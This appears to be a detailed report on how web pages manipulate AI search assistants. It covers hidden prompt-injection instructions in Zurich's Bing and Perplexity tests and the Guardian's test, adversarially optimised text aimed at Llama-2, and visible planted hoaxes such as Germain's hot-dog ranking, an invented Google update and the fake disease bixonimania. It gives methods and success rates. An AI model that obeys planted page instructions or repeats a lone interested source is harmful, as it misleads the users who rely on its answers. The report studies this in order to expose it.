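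People do paste a link into a chatbot and ask whether a product is any good, and the Guardian's result applies directly to them. It also applies to a seller who sends customers a link and expects some of them to check it with a chatbot. But it gives no estimate of how often a shopper who asks a question without supplying a link would get an answer based on such a page.

Academic tests have often skipped the search as well. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on getting content into AI answers, describes a 2024 experiment in which Pfrommer and colleagues moved a product up about three places in the recommendations from one of Perplexity's programming interfaces. They supplied the web addresses themselves, so the survey treats the result as evidence only about what happens after retrieval.

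### What OpenAI and outside researchers said

OpenAI did not directly answer questions about hidden text in search results. It told the technology site TechCrunch that it used a "variety of methods" against malicious websites and was continually improving, according to The Star's *ChatGPT search is vulnerable, can easily mislead users* (2025). In that reply, OpenAI did not say whether any of these methods applied to the Guardian's page, or whether it had changed anything because of the test.

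Jacob Larsen, a cybersecurity researcher whom the Guardian consulted, saw a high risk that people would build websites just to manipulate chatbots. heise online's *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search* reports that he also thought OpenAI could solve part of the problem. One expert told the Guardian that OpenAI knew about the weakness and might have fixed it by the time the article appeared.

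Karsten Nohl, chief scientist at the security firm SR Labs, compared language models to a child with a huge memory and little judgement, and said people should treat them as a "co-pilot" whose output needs checking. This advice is sensible but hard to follow when the text is invisible. A careful user who opened the Guardian's page would have seen that its reviews did not support ChatGPT's answer, but not why.

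The Guardian's article also covered a security researcher's finding that ChatGPT search could return malicious code from websites.

The Guardian's test was not the first demonstration of its kind on a live AI search product, though the Guardian believed it was and the Star repeats this. Riedl's test came before it, and a group in Zurich had published experiments on Bing and Perplexity six months earlier, also with fake cameras. Kumar and Lakkaraju had published their coffee machine experiments even earlier.

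### Coffee machines in a product list

Roose's coded text resembled that of Kumar and Lakkaraju, who worked with Llama-2, an open model from Meta. They gave the model a list of ten invented coffee machines with prices, ratings and descriptions, and a request from a customer who wanted something affordable. Llama-2 almost never recommended the ColdBrew Master, which cost $199.

The researchers then used an algorithm to write extra text for the ColdBrew Master's listing. It started with meaningless placeholders and replaced them piece by piece, keeping changes that made Llama-2 more likely to begin its answer with the machine's name. The result looked like gibberish. After 100 rounds of changes, the ColdBrew Master, previously absent from Llama-2's answer, ranked first, although it was still one of the more expensive machines on the list.

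However, the text's effect depended on the order in which the machines were listed. When Kumar and Lakkaraju shuffled the list, the text improved the ColdBrew Master's rank in only about 40% of 200 trials and made no difference in nearly all the others. When they repeated the experiment with the QuickBrew Express, an $89 machine that usually came second, the text lowered its rank on shuffled lists about as often as it raised it. Results for both machines improved a great deal when the algorithm also shuffled the list while generating the text.

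This matters for real websites because a seller can't control which other pages an assistant reads or in what order. The method also needs access to a model's internal calculations, which Meta publishes for Llama-2 but OpenAI does not for ChatGPT. Kumar and Lakkaraju cite earlier work in which similar text, developed on open models, affected GPT-4, but they did not test whether their coffee machine text would do the same.

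Gibberish in a product description is also easy to notice, a problem later researchers have tried to avoid. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025), for example, describes an attempt to write text that raises a product's rank while "remaining natural and hard to flag".

### Fake cameras on Bing and Perplexity

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr of ETH Zürich tested live products in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024). They put 50 pages advertising invented cameras, books and news stories on their own website. Some pages contained planted instructions, which the researchers could hide in tiny white letters. They then asked Perplexity and Bing Copilot, the successor to Bing Chat, for recommendations.

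One experiment compared two similar invented cameras. Without planted instructions, Bing Copilot recommended both every time. When the page for one camera contained planted instructions, Bing recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other. Since Bing had already been recommending that camera every time, the whole advantage came from Bing recommending the other one less often.

Another experiment set invented cameras against real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Bing recommended an invented camera 34.0% of the time without planted instructions and 59.4% of the time with them. It recommended the real cameras 57.9% of the time. The figures add up to more than 100% because Bing could recommend several cameras in one answer. The instructions made Bing recommend an unknown product about as often as famous brands, but it still left the product out of about four answers in ten.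 The Guardian's "always" came from an easier test, where ChatGPT was asked about one product on one page.

Explicit instructions worked best in these search experiments. But Nestaas and colleagues found that greeting the assistant by name and praising the product, without giving it any instructions, was sometimes enough. The Guardian's fake reviews had the same effect without addressing the assistant at all.

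Planted text could also change how an assistant treated someone else's page. The researchers put instructions on an invented news page for Bing to cite only another invented outlet, the Nachmittag Post. This worked at most 25% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% when a product page promoted its own product. But in 80% of the successful cases, Bing did not mention the page containing the instructions, so a user who followed every link in the answer would not have found the cause.

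If many sellers plant instructions, they may all end up worse off. When the researchers asked the assistants to choose among four products, each seller gained by adding instructions, whatever the others did. But as more pages contained instructions, the assistants recommended each product less often. Claude 3 Opus, one of the models Perplexity offered, often refused to recommend anything when it read several pages with planted instructions.

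The researchers told the companies about their results in March 2024. Microsoft acknowledged the problem and said it was building further protections.

### A planted page that assistants found

Most of the Zurich experiments also made the invented pages easy to find. The pages ranked too low to appear for an ordinary question, so the researchers named their own website in the question and listed the products they wanted. The assistants did search, but the planted pages had little competition. Nestaas and colleagues acknowledge that real users would not ask like this, but they accepted the bias because it kept their fake products out of other people's search results.

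They therefore ran one test with an ordinary question. Their research group, SPY Lab, has a page on the code-sharing site GitHub that already ranked near the top of searches for the group. The researchers added a footnote to it telling assistants to call that page the most reliable source about the lab and to leave out the lab's official website. Then they asked about SPY Lab without naming either site.

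They tried this ten times with each of three models on Perplexity. The model read the GitHub page in 23 of the 30 attempts, and repeated the planted statement in all 23. Bing Copilot also recommended the GitHub page as the best source in all five attempts, though in different words. Claude 3 Opus cited the official website in five of its seven answers, but in four of them it did so only to warn that the site could not be trusted.

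In the Perplexity results, the assistants found the page about three-quarters of the time and repeated the planted statement every time they read it. The Guardian's test could not separate these two risks. If the researchers had supplied the page's address, the first figure would have been 100% and would not have measured how well search finds the page.

A well-known page about its own owner, like Riedl's profile, is about as easy to find as a page can be. A new camera site would be much harder to find. The test also doesn't show whether hidden text would hurt a page's ranking, because the researchers describe the planted text only as a footnote and do not say that they hid it.

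A page may not need to rank very high, however. Nestaas and colleagues asked Bing Copilot about popular films, people, recipes and other subjects, then looked up the ranks of the pages it had read. In half of the searches, at least one of those pages ranked below tenth on Bing, too low for the first page of results, so a person would probably never have opened it.

### What later studies found

Models have changed a great deal since 2024, and recent experiments suggest that the Guardian's hidden instructions would now be one of the weaker ways to mislead them. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. It gave them real search results with some pages replaced by planted ones, and counted how often a model recommended the product or service that the planted pages promoted.

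Hidden instructions succeeded in two of 572 cases, or 0.3%, and hidden claims in 2.4%. A single visible page that looked like the work of a respectable institution succeeded in 14.2% of cases, and three visible pages that seemed to agree independently succeeded in 24.8%. This order fits the Guardian's result, in which fake reviews worked without a command. The gap between hidden claims and hidden instructions was especially wide with Gemini 3 Flash, where claims succeeded in 18.2% of cases and instructions in 2.3%.

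These figures do not show what would happen if somebody repeated the Guardian's test today. The researchers used their own search program instead of the ChatGPT website, and they did not hide text by making it white on a white background. Their models also received up to ten search results at once, while the Guardian had directed ChatGPT to a single page.

*One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026) tested only visible text. Luo and Chen saved real search results for 225 products, replaced the names of real brands with invented ones, and gave the altered pages to 12 models. With three altered pages at the top of the results, the models recommended the invented brand in 13.3% to 73.8% of cases. The models were easiest to mislead about restaurants, where they recognized few brands, and hardest about phones and computers. If that pattern holds for cameras, the Guardian's fake camera may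 have been relatively hard to promote.

The altered page's position mattered even more. One altered page misled the two most vulnerable models in 27% of cases when it was the top result, but in only 1% to 4% when it ranked second to tenth. In the Zurich news experiment, by contrast, planted instructions worked best on the last page that Bing read. Perhaps the first page influences models most when they search for facts, and the last page when they follow instructions, but this is a guess because the studies used different models and tasks.

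Both 2026 experiments inserted the planted pages into the search results by hand, so neither measured how hard it is to get a page into them. Luo and Chen offer some evidence that it may not be very hard. In their searches, which were mostly in Chinese, the top result was a forum, blog or similar page where any account holder can post 52.4% of the time. They also cite a China Central Television investigation, broadcast in March 2026, into companies that sell this kind of promotion. The companies could get an invented brand into the top recommendations of major Chinese assistants within hours by posting fake reviews online.

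## The BBC reporter's hot dog article, 2026

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published a false article on his own website to see whether chatbots would repeat it. Everything on the page was visible to visitors. His question did not name the site, so the chatbots had to find the page by searching, which ChatGPT had not needed to do in the Guardian's test.

Germain was following up a tip from Lily Ray, a search engine optimisation specialist, who had told him that people all over the web were changing what AI tools say just by publishing posts on their own sites. In *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, a Scientific American podcast interview, he explains that he wanted to plant something silly about himself to draw attention to a serious problem. He chose hot dogs because he thought it might be unethical to call himself the best technology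 reporter.

### What he claimed and what the assistants answered

Germain spent 20 minutes writing "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". He claimed that competitive hot dog eating was a popular hobby among technology reporters and based his ranking on the 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship, which does not exist. He ranked himself first and, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, credited himself with eating 7.5 hot dogs. The rest of the list mixed invented reporters with real ones who had given him permission.

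Less than 24 hours later, the reporter asked about the best hot-dog-eating tech journalists. According to his summary, quoted in *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026), Google repeated the material from his website in both the Gemini app and AI Overviews, and ChatGPT repeated it too, but Claude "wasn't fooled".

In the title of his post, Schneier attributes the effect to training, the same mistake he and Donath had made about Riedl. The effect appeared within a day, which points to retrieval instead.

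The invented championship and the 7.5 hot dogs worked as markers, so Germain had good evidence that three products from two companies had used his page. His summary does not show how often each product used it.

Claude's result is harder to interpret. Gizmodo suggests that Claude was either more discerning or slower to pick up the article. Claude could have found the page and distrusted it, searched without finding it, or answered without searching. "Wasn't fooled" could describe any of these, but only the first would show good judgement. An answer saying that the only evidence was a page written by the supposed champion would have shown that Claude found the page and distrusted it.

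### Links to the only source

Germain wrote in his BBC article that Gemini's answers did not show where the information came from. The other assistants that repeated his claims linked to his page, but their answers rarely mentioned that it was the only source on the subject.

An assistant could have told the user in one sentence that its only source was written by the man it ranked first. It would not have needed to decide whether the championship was real.

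Germain argues that people using an ordinary search engine would land on his website, see him calling himself the world's greatest hot-dog-eating journalist, and suspect bias. People reading an AI answer can still follow its link to the site, but he thinks few do. He told Scientific American that Google's traffic to other sites had fallen by as much as 70% for certain kinds of search. Google's head of search, Liz Reid (2025), had written in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that total clicks from search results to websites were "relatively stable" compared with the year before, and that outside reports of dramatic declines often relied on flawed methods.

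Both could be right, because clicks can fall steeply for some searches while the total stays stable. Reid herself says that people looking for a quick answer may not click further. Someone asking who holds a hot dog title likely wants a quick answer, so the link probably protected few of the people who might have asked.

### "This is not satire"

Germain says the assistants sometimes noted that the article might be a joke. He then added "this is not satire" to the article, and he says that for a while afterwards the assistants "seemed to take it more seriously".

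The line is a planted claim about the page itself. The assistants should have ignored it, because a hoaxer can deny a hoax as easily as anyone else. If it removed their doubts, they had been relying on the article's tone and its author's word. They could have looked for other evidence of the championship, such as a local news report or a list of past winners.

"Seemed" is a fair word for this evidence, because assistants give different answers to the same question and warnings could have become rarer by chance. Suppose Germain had collected 20 answers before the change and 20 after it, with six warnings in the first batch and two in the second. If the eight warnings had fallen at random among the 40 answers, the second batch would have had two or fewer about 12% of the time. He would have needed more answers than that, or a second page on an equally silly subject without the added line, to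 tell whether the line made a difference.

In 2024, after AI Overviews gave users some absurd advice, Google announced that it had limited the use of satirical and humorous content. Its systems would have to recognise such content first, and a statement on the page that it isn't satire might make that harder. Germain's observation fits this explanation, but he saw the same change across chatbots in general, so Google's filter can't fully explain it.

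### Why he had no need to hide anything

Invisible text lets a page show one thing to visitors and another to an assistant. The Guardian needed it to put hidden praise alongside bad reviews. Roose needed it because a visible request for flattery would have looked odd on a columnist's website. Germain did not need it because he wanted people and machines to read the same article, and his site had few visitors who might object.

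Germain was also writing in a data void. Gizmodo points out that Google's record of searches on the topic is a flat line, which makes the topic easy for a single page to dominate. The record measures searches rather than published pages, but writers have little reason to cover a subject that nobody looks up. With no rivals, his page was almost certain to rank first, the position in which Luo and Chen's altered pages had the most influence.

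The page also matched the question closely. Germain asked who the best hot-dog-eating tech journalists were, and his headline was about the best tech journalists at eating hot dogs. The article below it ranked them, with names, a score and an event. A good answer would take the same form, so an assistant only had to shorten the article.

Companies use the same format to sell things. Germain cites a study of searches for the best product or service of some kind. In roughly 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a post on a company's own blog that ranked the company first. Ray argues in *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win* that most brands used to be uncomfortable showing such openly biased content to human readers. She writes that thousands of companies, particularly those that sell to other businesses, began to publish it once it became clear that it influenced AI answers.

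If she is right, embarrassment used to discourage companies somewhat from publishing this kind of page. It discourages them less when customers read only the assistant's summary, because the summary leaves out that the company ranked itself first on its own website.

### The hula-hooping traffic cops

Germain then published a second article, about the traffic cops who were best at hula-hooping. He made up the officers, assigned them to police departments and explained how each had become famous. The Donut's *It’s surprisingly easy to ‘hack’ the leading AI chatbots* (2026) reports that this worked in much the same way as the hot dog article.

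The repetition makes it less likely that the first result was a fluke or depended on Germain's standing. He is a real technology journalist, so an assistant might reasonably treat his website as a good source about technology journalists, just as Riedl's profile was a good source about Riedl, but he has no such connection with traffic policing.

The second list also makes it easier to tell whether an answer came from Germain's page. An assistant with no information about hot dogs may still name some well-known technology journalists, so a real reporter's name is weak evidence that it used the page. The hula-hooping officers do not exist, so an answer that names one of them with the police department listed on the page almost certainly comes from there.

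### Are such searches too uncommon to matter?

Google told the BBC that many of these manipulations involve extremely uncommon searches, which do not reflect what users normally experience. It said there may be little good information on such subjects, and that these data voids can lead to poor results. The Donut quotes Google's claim that the ranking systems behind its search AI "keep results 99% spam-free".

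The company had defended itself in similar terms two years earlier. In May 2024, AI Overviews told people to put glue on pizza to keep the cheese from sliding off and to eat at least one small rock a day. A spokesperson said the examples came from "generally very uncommon queries" (Fortune, 2024). In *AI Overviews*, a blog post from the same period, Google explained that practically nobody had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" before screenshots of the answer spread. Hardly any website had discussed the question seriously, but a geological software company had republished a satirical article about it. The AI Overview linked to one of the few pages on the subject.

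This was very similar to the hot dog case, but unplanned. Google said in 2024 that it had made more than a dozen technical improvements, including better detection of nonsensical searches that should not produce an AI Overview. Less than two years later, an AI Overview appeared for Germain's question. The detection may have missed the question because it isn't nonsensical, since journalists do eat hot dogs and eating contests exist. The false claim was in the web page, so a filter on questions could not catch it.

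Ray, who has also tested Google with an invented search update, told the BBC that the company's reply missed the point. Google itself says 15% of its daily searches are completely new and AI encourages people to ask more specific questions.

Google's own statements support her on both counts. New searches are common, although AI has not made them a larger share of the total. Search Engine Journal's *Google Revisits 15% Unseen Queries Statistic In Context Of AI Search* reports a talk by John Mueller of Google, who was surprised that the share had not shrunk over the years. He had also expected language models to increase it, but they had not. The evidence for longer questions is better. *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S.* (Shivani Mohan, 2026) describes a year of AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search, which has more than a billion users a month. The average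 search there is three times as long as a traditional one.

The share of searches open to manipulation may be smaller than 15%, because a search can be new to Google only because someone has misspelled a word or combined familiar subjects in an unfamiliar way. Google often demonstrates its AI with requests such as a seven-day plan of cheap microwave meals for a student in a dormitory. Pixel Envy's *Google Comments on Its Sloppy Summaries* found that people search for even a shortened version so rarely that Google's public tool has no data on it. The blog rightly objects that Google can hardly advertise its product for rare questions and then excuse its mistakes because the questions are rare. But the example also shows the weakness in Ray's argument, because the web is full of material on cheap meals and microwave cooking, and one planted page would have to compete with all of it.

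The dispute therefore depends on the share of searches in which an assistant relies on one or two pages from an interested party, a figure neither side gives. Even a small share could affect many people, though Google could truthfully call each of these searches uncommon. Fifteen percent of a billion searches is 150 million. If one in a thousand of those turned up a planted page with no competing pages (a rate invented for illustration), 150,000 answers would be misleading.

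In its 2024 post, Google reported finding content that broke its policies on fewer than one in seven million unique searches that produced an AI Overview. That rate covers content such as harmful or obscene material, so a false claim about a hot dog champion would probably not count.

An average over all searches is also a poor guide to deliberate manipulation, because the manipulator chooses the subject. A seller could create a data void by inventing a name for an ingredient and printing it on the packet. The few people who searched for the name would be the seller's customers.

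Some of Germain's other examples do not fit Google's description. Gizmodo lists answers about the best hair transplant clinics in Turkey and the best companies for retirement accounts that hold gold. Those answers took their material from press releases promoting the companies that ranked highly. In another case, an AI tool repeated a cannabis brand's false claim that its gummies had no side effects. Many people have a reason to ask such questions, and many pages cover them. If these are data voids, they are so in Golebiewski and boyd's wider sense, in which material exists but is deeply problematic.

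Google's argument is strong for the hot dog example but weak for the hair transplant one. Ray is right that people routinely make rare searches on Google, but a test in a data void can't show how vulnerable most of those searches are.

### Retests after the exposure

After the BBC published Germain's story, assistants could find both his false article about himself and hot dogs and reports explaining the hoax, so a correct answer was no longer good evidence that an assistant had used judgement about the false article.

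Gizmodo asked Google "Which tech journalists can eat the most hot dogs?" The AI Overview replied that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. When Gizmodo pressed further, the AI mentioned a "misinformation case" and described a "recent study" in which AI systems had named a fictional champion. It did not name Germain or link to his page or the BBC's report. The answer wrongly called a reporter's stunt a study, but it shows that Google's system had by then picked up some account of the hoax.

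ChatGPT first gave Gizmodo a list of hypothetical champions, saying that no data was available. It ranked Kara Swisher first, followed by Casey Newton and Nilay Patel, with an honourable mention for Taylor Lorenz. All four are well-known technology journalists. ChatGPT may not have searched the web for this answer. When Gizmodo asked for real information, it mentioned Germain's title but dismissed it, saying the claim came mainly from "a single misleading or humorous source". It linked to his article, several follow-ups and his own Bluesky post about the experiment.

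Gizmodo took these answers as a sign that the companies had noticed the hoax and updated their products. They may have, but the answers would probably have changed without any update. A chatbot that summarises whatever it finds will stop repeating a hoax as fact once its searches turn up articles exposing it. ChatGPT's remark about a single source was a kind of warning that had rarely appeared at the start, but it came with links to follow-up articles that could have supplied it.

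The Donut got a different result from Google than Gizmodo did. It reports that the trick still worked on AI Overviews late on 23 February, after several articles had explained it. Gizmodo's test was probably from the same month, because Grok listed Gizmodo among the outlets covering the story on 25 February. The two sites may have worded their questions differently, or Google's answer may have varied between searches. People who asked did not reliably get the published correction.

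An anonymous reader of Schneier's blog pasted Grok's answer into a comment without giving the question. The answer begins by calling Germain the "current reigning (and self-proclaimed) champion" among tech journalists. It says his article was deliberately fake, reproduces the top of the ranking, and explains how ChatGPT and Google's products had repeated it as true. It names Schneier's blog among the places that had covered the stunt. The comment appeared less than four hours after Schneier's post, so Grok had evidently found a page that was only hours old.

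Grok repeated the planted claim without endorsing it, as ChatGPT had done with Roose's moon prize, but Grok could draw on reports explaining that the championship was invented. Its answer is good evidence that it can summarise a news story, but doesn't show what it would have said on the first day, when only the false article existed.

After the hoax was exposed, an answer that calls the hot dog article "satire" may not reflect the assistant's own judgement. eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026) describes Germain's article as satirical, and an assistant could have copied that description. The joke warnings that Germain saw before he published his story about the hoax are better evidence of judgement. No report of the hoax existed yet, so the assistants must have based those warnings on the page itself or on information they already had.

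Testing judgement now would require a false claim that nobody had exposed. The hula-hooping article comes closest, since most of the coverage was about hot dogs. During the Scientific American interview, host Kendra Pierre-Louis searched Google for "best traffic cops at Hula-Hooping". The AI Overview brought up Germain's website and described Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, who supposedly directed traffic with hoops and reduced accidents. It also described Officer Maria "The Spinner" Rodriguez of Miami as known for keeping three hoops spinning while she worked. Pierre-Louis did not read out any warning that either officer might be fictional.

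Science Quickly's *A tech journalist, some hot dogs and an AI hoax* (2026) dates the episode to 4 March, so Google's system was still endorsing Germain's invented officers after the company had replied to his questions about the problem. This was a single search, and its wording nearly matched the subject of his article. Still, it suggests that the hot dog answers improved more because of the news coverage than because Google had become better in general at handling a lone, unsupported page.

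### A failed imitation

Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to take the title from Germain. He told Scientific American that she published an article about a later contest, which he thought she had set in Paris, and ranked herself first. But when someone asked Google or ChatGPT (he could not remember which), it answered that Germain was still the reigning champion.

Germain's main explanation is that he had more "search engine juice". His claim now appeared on his own site, in his BBC article and in several blog posts, while hers appeared only on her page. The BBC article said that his claim was false, but he believes it still helped him by connecting his name with the title. If so, the exposure gave assistants the information to reject the claim but also made it easier to find and harder to displace.

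Her attempt may also have failed simply because the search engine had not yet indexed her article, or because the assistant found it but relied on the older one. She could have narrowed this down by checking whether an ordinary search returned her page. Germain also doesn't say in his retelling whether the assistant presented him as a real champion or, as Grok did, as a self-proclaimed one.

The result is weak evidence that assistants had become harder to fool, because Germain had written about a subject nobody else had covered, while Notopoulos was competing with him, the BBC and everyone who had retold the story. If she had chosen a contest involving another food, she too would have started with no competing coverage.

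## An invented search update, company and disease

When assistants first repeated Germain's hot dog article, no other page contradicted it. Other testers chose subjects where an assistant could check a false claim against other information. Google normally announces major changes to its search engine, a company can deny rumours on its own website, and there are real diagnoses an assistant could give instead of an invented disease.

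### A Google update approved over pizza

Lily Ray, who had given Germain his tip, ran her own test in January 2026. She published an AI-generated article on her personal blog about an invented Google core update, a broad change to how Google ranks pages. As a marker, she included the detail that Google had approved the update "between slices of leftover pizza".

Ray reports in *The AI Slop Loop* that AI Overviews repeated the story within 24 hours. The AI Overview first said that Google had released a core update that month. This alone is weak evidence that it drew on her article, because Google releases core updates regularly and a chatbot could guess. When Ray asked about the pizza, the AI Overview confirmed that detail too and connected it to Google's real trouble with pizza questions in 2024. Her question had already mentioned pizza, which weakens the evidence, but an assistant that had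 not retrieved her article would have had little reason to link pizza with a ranking change.

Google's own AI Overviews gave users the false story about a January Google update. ChatGPT repeated it too, but warned that it did not match Google's formal communications. Nobody had published a page saying that the update was fictional, but ChatGPT could still raise a doubt because Google would have announced a real update and hadn't.

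Ray deleted the article after people told her they had seen the false news in their feeds and on sites that copy other sites' content. Deleting a page does not remove the copies, and an assistant may treat each copy as a separate source. Perplexity had earlier told Ray about a "September 2025 Perspectives update", which also never happened, and cited the blogs of two marketing agencies. She suspects that the update originated in an AI-written article and that other automated sites copied it, though she did not trace the original. Months later, assistants were still describing the update as real.

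Jon Goodey, another search specialist, noticed that an AI tool had made up a story about a March 2026 core update, and published it to see what would happen. The story reached Google's search results and AI Overviews, according to Search Engine Journal's *SEO Test Shows It’s Trivial To Rank Misinformation On Google*. The trade press ignored it, but some independent specialists passed it on without checking. Google did release a core update that March, so an assistant that only confirmed there was an update could have been right.

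### A paperweight company with an official denial

In *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment*, Makosiewicz (2025) tested a company's own website against false pages about it. He works for Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, and in the article he recommends one of them for tracking AI products' answers about brands. Ahrefs benefits if companies worry about AI misinformation, so his conclusions need checking against his figures.

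He built a website for Xarumei, an invented maker of luxury paperweights, and listed one paperweight at $8,251. The name had returned no results on Google. He had Grok write 56 questions, most with a false premise, such as a celebrity endorsement or a defective batch, and put them to eight AI products. This first round gave him a baseline. Riedl, Roose and Germain did not report one.

For the second round he published an official FAQ and three false accounts. In the FAQ, Xarumei denied various rumours and declined to give out figures such as its revenue. The false accounts contradicted the FAQ and each other:

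- A blog described 23 "master artisans" in Nova City, California, a place that does not exist.
- A supposed insider on Reddit wrote about a founder called Robert Martinez and a workshop in Seattle with 11 artisans.
- An "investigation" on the publishing site Medium debunked the more obvious lies, then introduced a founder called Jennifer Lawson, a warehouse in Portland, Oregon, and detailed production figures.

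Makosiewicz asked the same 56 questions again:

| Product | Before the FAQ and false accounts | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-5 | Right on 53 or 54 of 56 questions | Cited the FAQ in most answers |
| Gemini and Google's AI Mode | Often refused to treat Xarumei as real | Adopted the Medium and Reddit stories |
| Perplexity | Failed about 40% of questions, confusing Xarumei with the phone maker Xiaomi | Repeated false founders, cities and figures |
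| Grok | Mixed correct answers with inventions | Repeated false founders, cities and figures |
| Copilot | Handled neutral questions but invented answers to leading ones | Blended the three false accounts |
| Claude | Said the brand did not exist | Said the brand did not exist |

Gemini and Perplexity each repeated planted claims in about 37% to 39% of their answers, or 21 to 22 of 56. The two ChatGPT versions did so in under 7%, at most three answers each, and cited the FAQ in 84% of answers. Makosiewicz writes that AI chose specific fiction over vague truth "almost every time", but he gives no count for that comparison. Even Gemini and Perplexity gave more answers without planted claims than with them.

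Gemini showed the clearest effect. Its answers expressed doubt that Xarumei existed until the false accounts appeared, then described the company's staff and output as fact. When Makosiewicz asked about the workshop in Nova City, Gemini correctly answered that the location was fictional, but gave Portland as the company's real location. He thinks the models repeated the Medium article's claims because it debunked other lies first. He may be right, but the article also contained many specific figures, and he did not test a version without the debunking.

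ChatGPT's result does not clearly show that an official denial helps, because both versions had answered nearly every question correctly before the FAQ existed and may not have repeated the false accounts even without it. Makosiewicz published all the material for the second round together and ran no round with only the false accounts. He also tested every product except AI Mode through its programming interface, and Guerra and colleagues found that ChatGPT's interface did not match its consumer version.

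Claude never repeated a planted claim, but it never used the official website either. As with the hot dog article, its answers don't show how it would have judged the false pages if it had read them.

### A vague denial against a detailed lie

Roger Montti objected to the experiment in Search Engine Journal's *Ahrefs Tested AI Misinformation, But Proved Something Else*. He counted 49 of its 56 questions as leading. A question about the defect rate of Xarumei's glass paperweights, for example, assumes that the company makes them and that some are defective. The false accounts supplied the kind of details needed to answer these questions, while the FAQ mostly denied claims or withheld details. Montti concluded that the models favored pages that answered the question, whether or not the pages were true.

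He is right that the test can't separate the effect of truth from the effect of detail, because the official page was both truer and vaguer than the rival pages it lost to. Makosiewicz could have separated the two effects by inventing two companies, putting a staff count and an address in only one company's FAQ, and publishing equally detailed false pages about both.

Montti also argues that Xarumei was not a real brand and had no history or outside references, so its website was no more official than the other pages and there were no truths or lies to choose between. This goes too far, because a company's own website is normally the best source for where it is based, and ChatGPT recognised the FAQ as official when it cited it. But his point does limit how widely the result applies, since a well-known company has years of news reports and reviews that agree about its location, while Xarumei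 had one website that was a few weeks old.

A real company's experience provides some evidence that a specific answer can work. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, found AI products repeating a claim that it had "high account manager turnover", which it traced to one 2018 review that several directories had copied. Seer Interactive's *GEO Experiment* reports that the agency published its actual staff retention rate, 79.2%. Perplexity cited the figure the same day, and the claim appeared only twice more before it stopped. The citations had stopped by February, after Perplexity changed the sources it used.

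The agency tested its own reputation and used no control. Its figure also covered the whole team, so it did not directly refute a complaint about account managers. An assistant that accepted the figure as a rebuttal may have done so because the number was precise and on the right subject. The false accounts of Xarumei exploited much the same weakness.

### An eye disease called bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented a disease called bixonimania in early 2024. Its supposed symptoms are sore, pink eyelids caused by blue light from screens. She told *Scientific American* ("This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably") that she wanted to show her students, many of them in medicine, how information gets into language models. She consulted physicians and patients about how to keep the experiment from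 doing harm. *Nature* reported on the experiment in April 2026.

According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team published two blog posts on Medium and two preprints, which are scientific papers that have not been peer reviewed. The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), describes a program that looked for the disease in millions of images and puts its frequency at roughly 1 in 90,000 people. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a trial in which volunteers spent up to 12 hours a day under a blue lamp for four weeks and their eyelids turned pinker.

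The team left many warning signs. Doctors use "mania" for psychiatric conditions, not for eye diseases. The lead author is Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, whose name Osmanovic Thunström translates as "the Lying Loser", and his university does not exist. The second preprint has "r-BS design" in its title and lists "fifty made-up individuals" among its participants. The Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation funded it "for its work in advanced trickery". Smithsonian magazine, citing *Nature*, reports that at least one of the papers contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up."

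Spotting some of the errors takes more knowledge. The second preprint sorts participants into skin types Q and Z on the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six numbered types. It also defines blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, a range that runs from green to red.

But the preprint also has false credentials. Three of its nine references are supposed journal articles with bixonimania in their titles, and two of those are dated 2023, before the team invented the disease. An assistant that checked the reference list for earlier research would have found what looked like studies of bixonimania.

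### What the chatbots answered

Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Gemini said too much blue light caused it and advised seeing an eye specialist, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* reports that an unnamed AI tool gave the condition's frequency as 1 in 90,000.

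Copilot's answer about bixonimania came before the fake studies were online, so they can't have been its source. To Vima's *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026) dates the answer to 13 April 2024. The team submitted the first preprint two days later, and the server posted it on 26 April. If Copilot drew on any page about bixonimania, it was probably one of the blog posts. Many retellings still attribute the chatbots' answers to the studies. Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real*, for example, says chatbots began describing the illness within weeks of the studies appearing online.

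Copilot may have described bixonimania without reading any of the planted pages. Some of the questions used the disease's name, and a chatbot can answer as if an unfamiliar name were real. Copilot did this in Makosiewicz's first round, when he asked why everyone was praising Xarumei's paperweights and it made up reasons. The reports on bixonimania include no answers from before the blog posts, so there is no baseline. The figure of 1 in 90,000 is much better evidence that a chatbot used the planted text, because it is unlikely to have guessed that number. The figure appears in the first preprint, though an earlier blog post may also have contained it.

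Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment expecting her pages to enter Common Crawl, a large public collection of web text that AI companies use to train models. But the early answers came within weeks, which suggests the chatbots found the pages through search, as with Germain's article. Later models could have learned about the disease in training. Asking them with search switched off would have shown whether they had.

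Chatbots were more cautious when she described symptoms without naming the disease. They first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. She ruled these out and mentioned long hours at a screen and an interest in blue-light glasses. They suggested bixonimania only after several more conditions, and by then she had given them most of the description in her own papers.

### What a medical subject changes

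For a question about sore eyelids, the false pages competed with a large amount of reliable material, and the real diagnoses came first. They had no competition when the question named bixonimania, because doctors do not publish pages denying a disease before someone invents it. Makosiewicz could deny the rumours about Xarumei in his FAQ only because he was also planting them.

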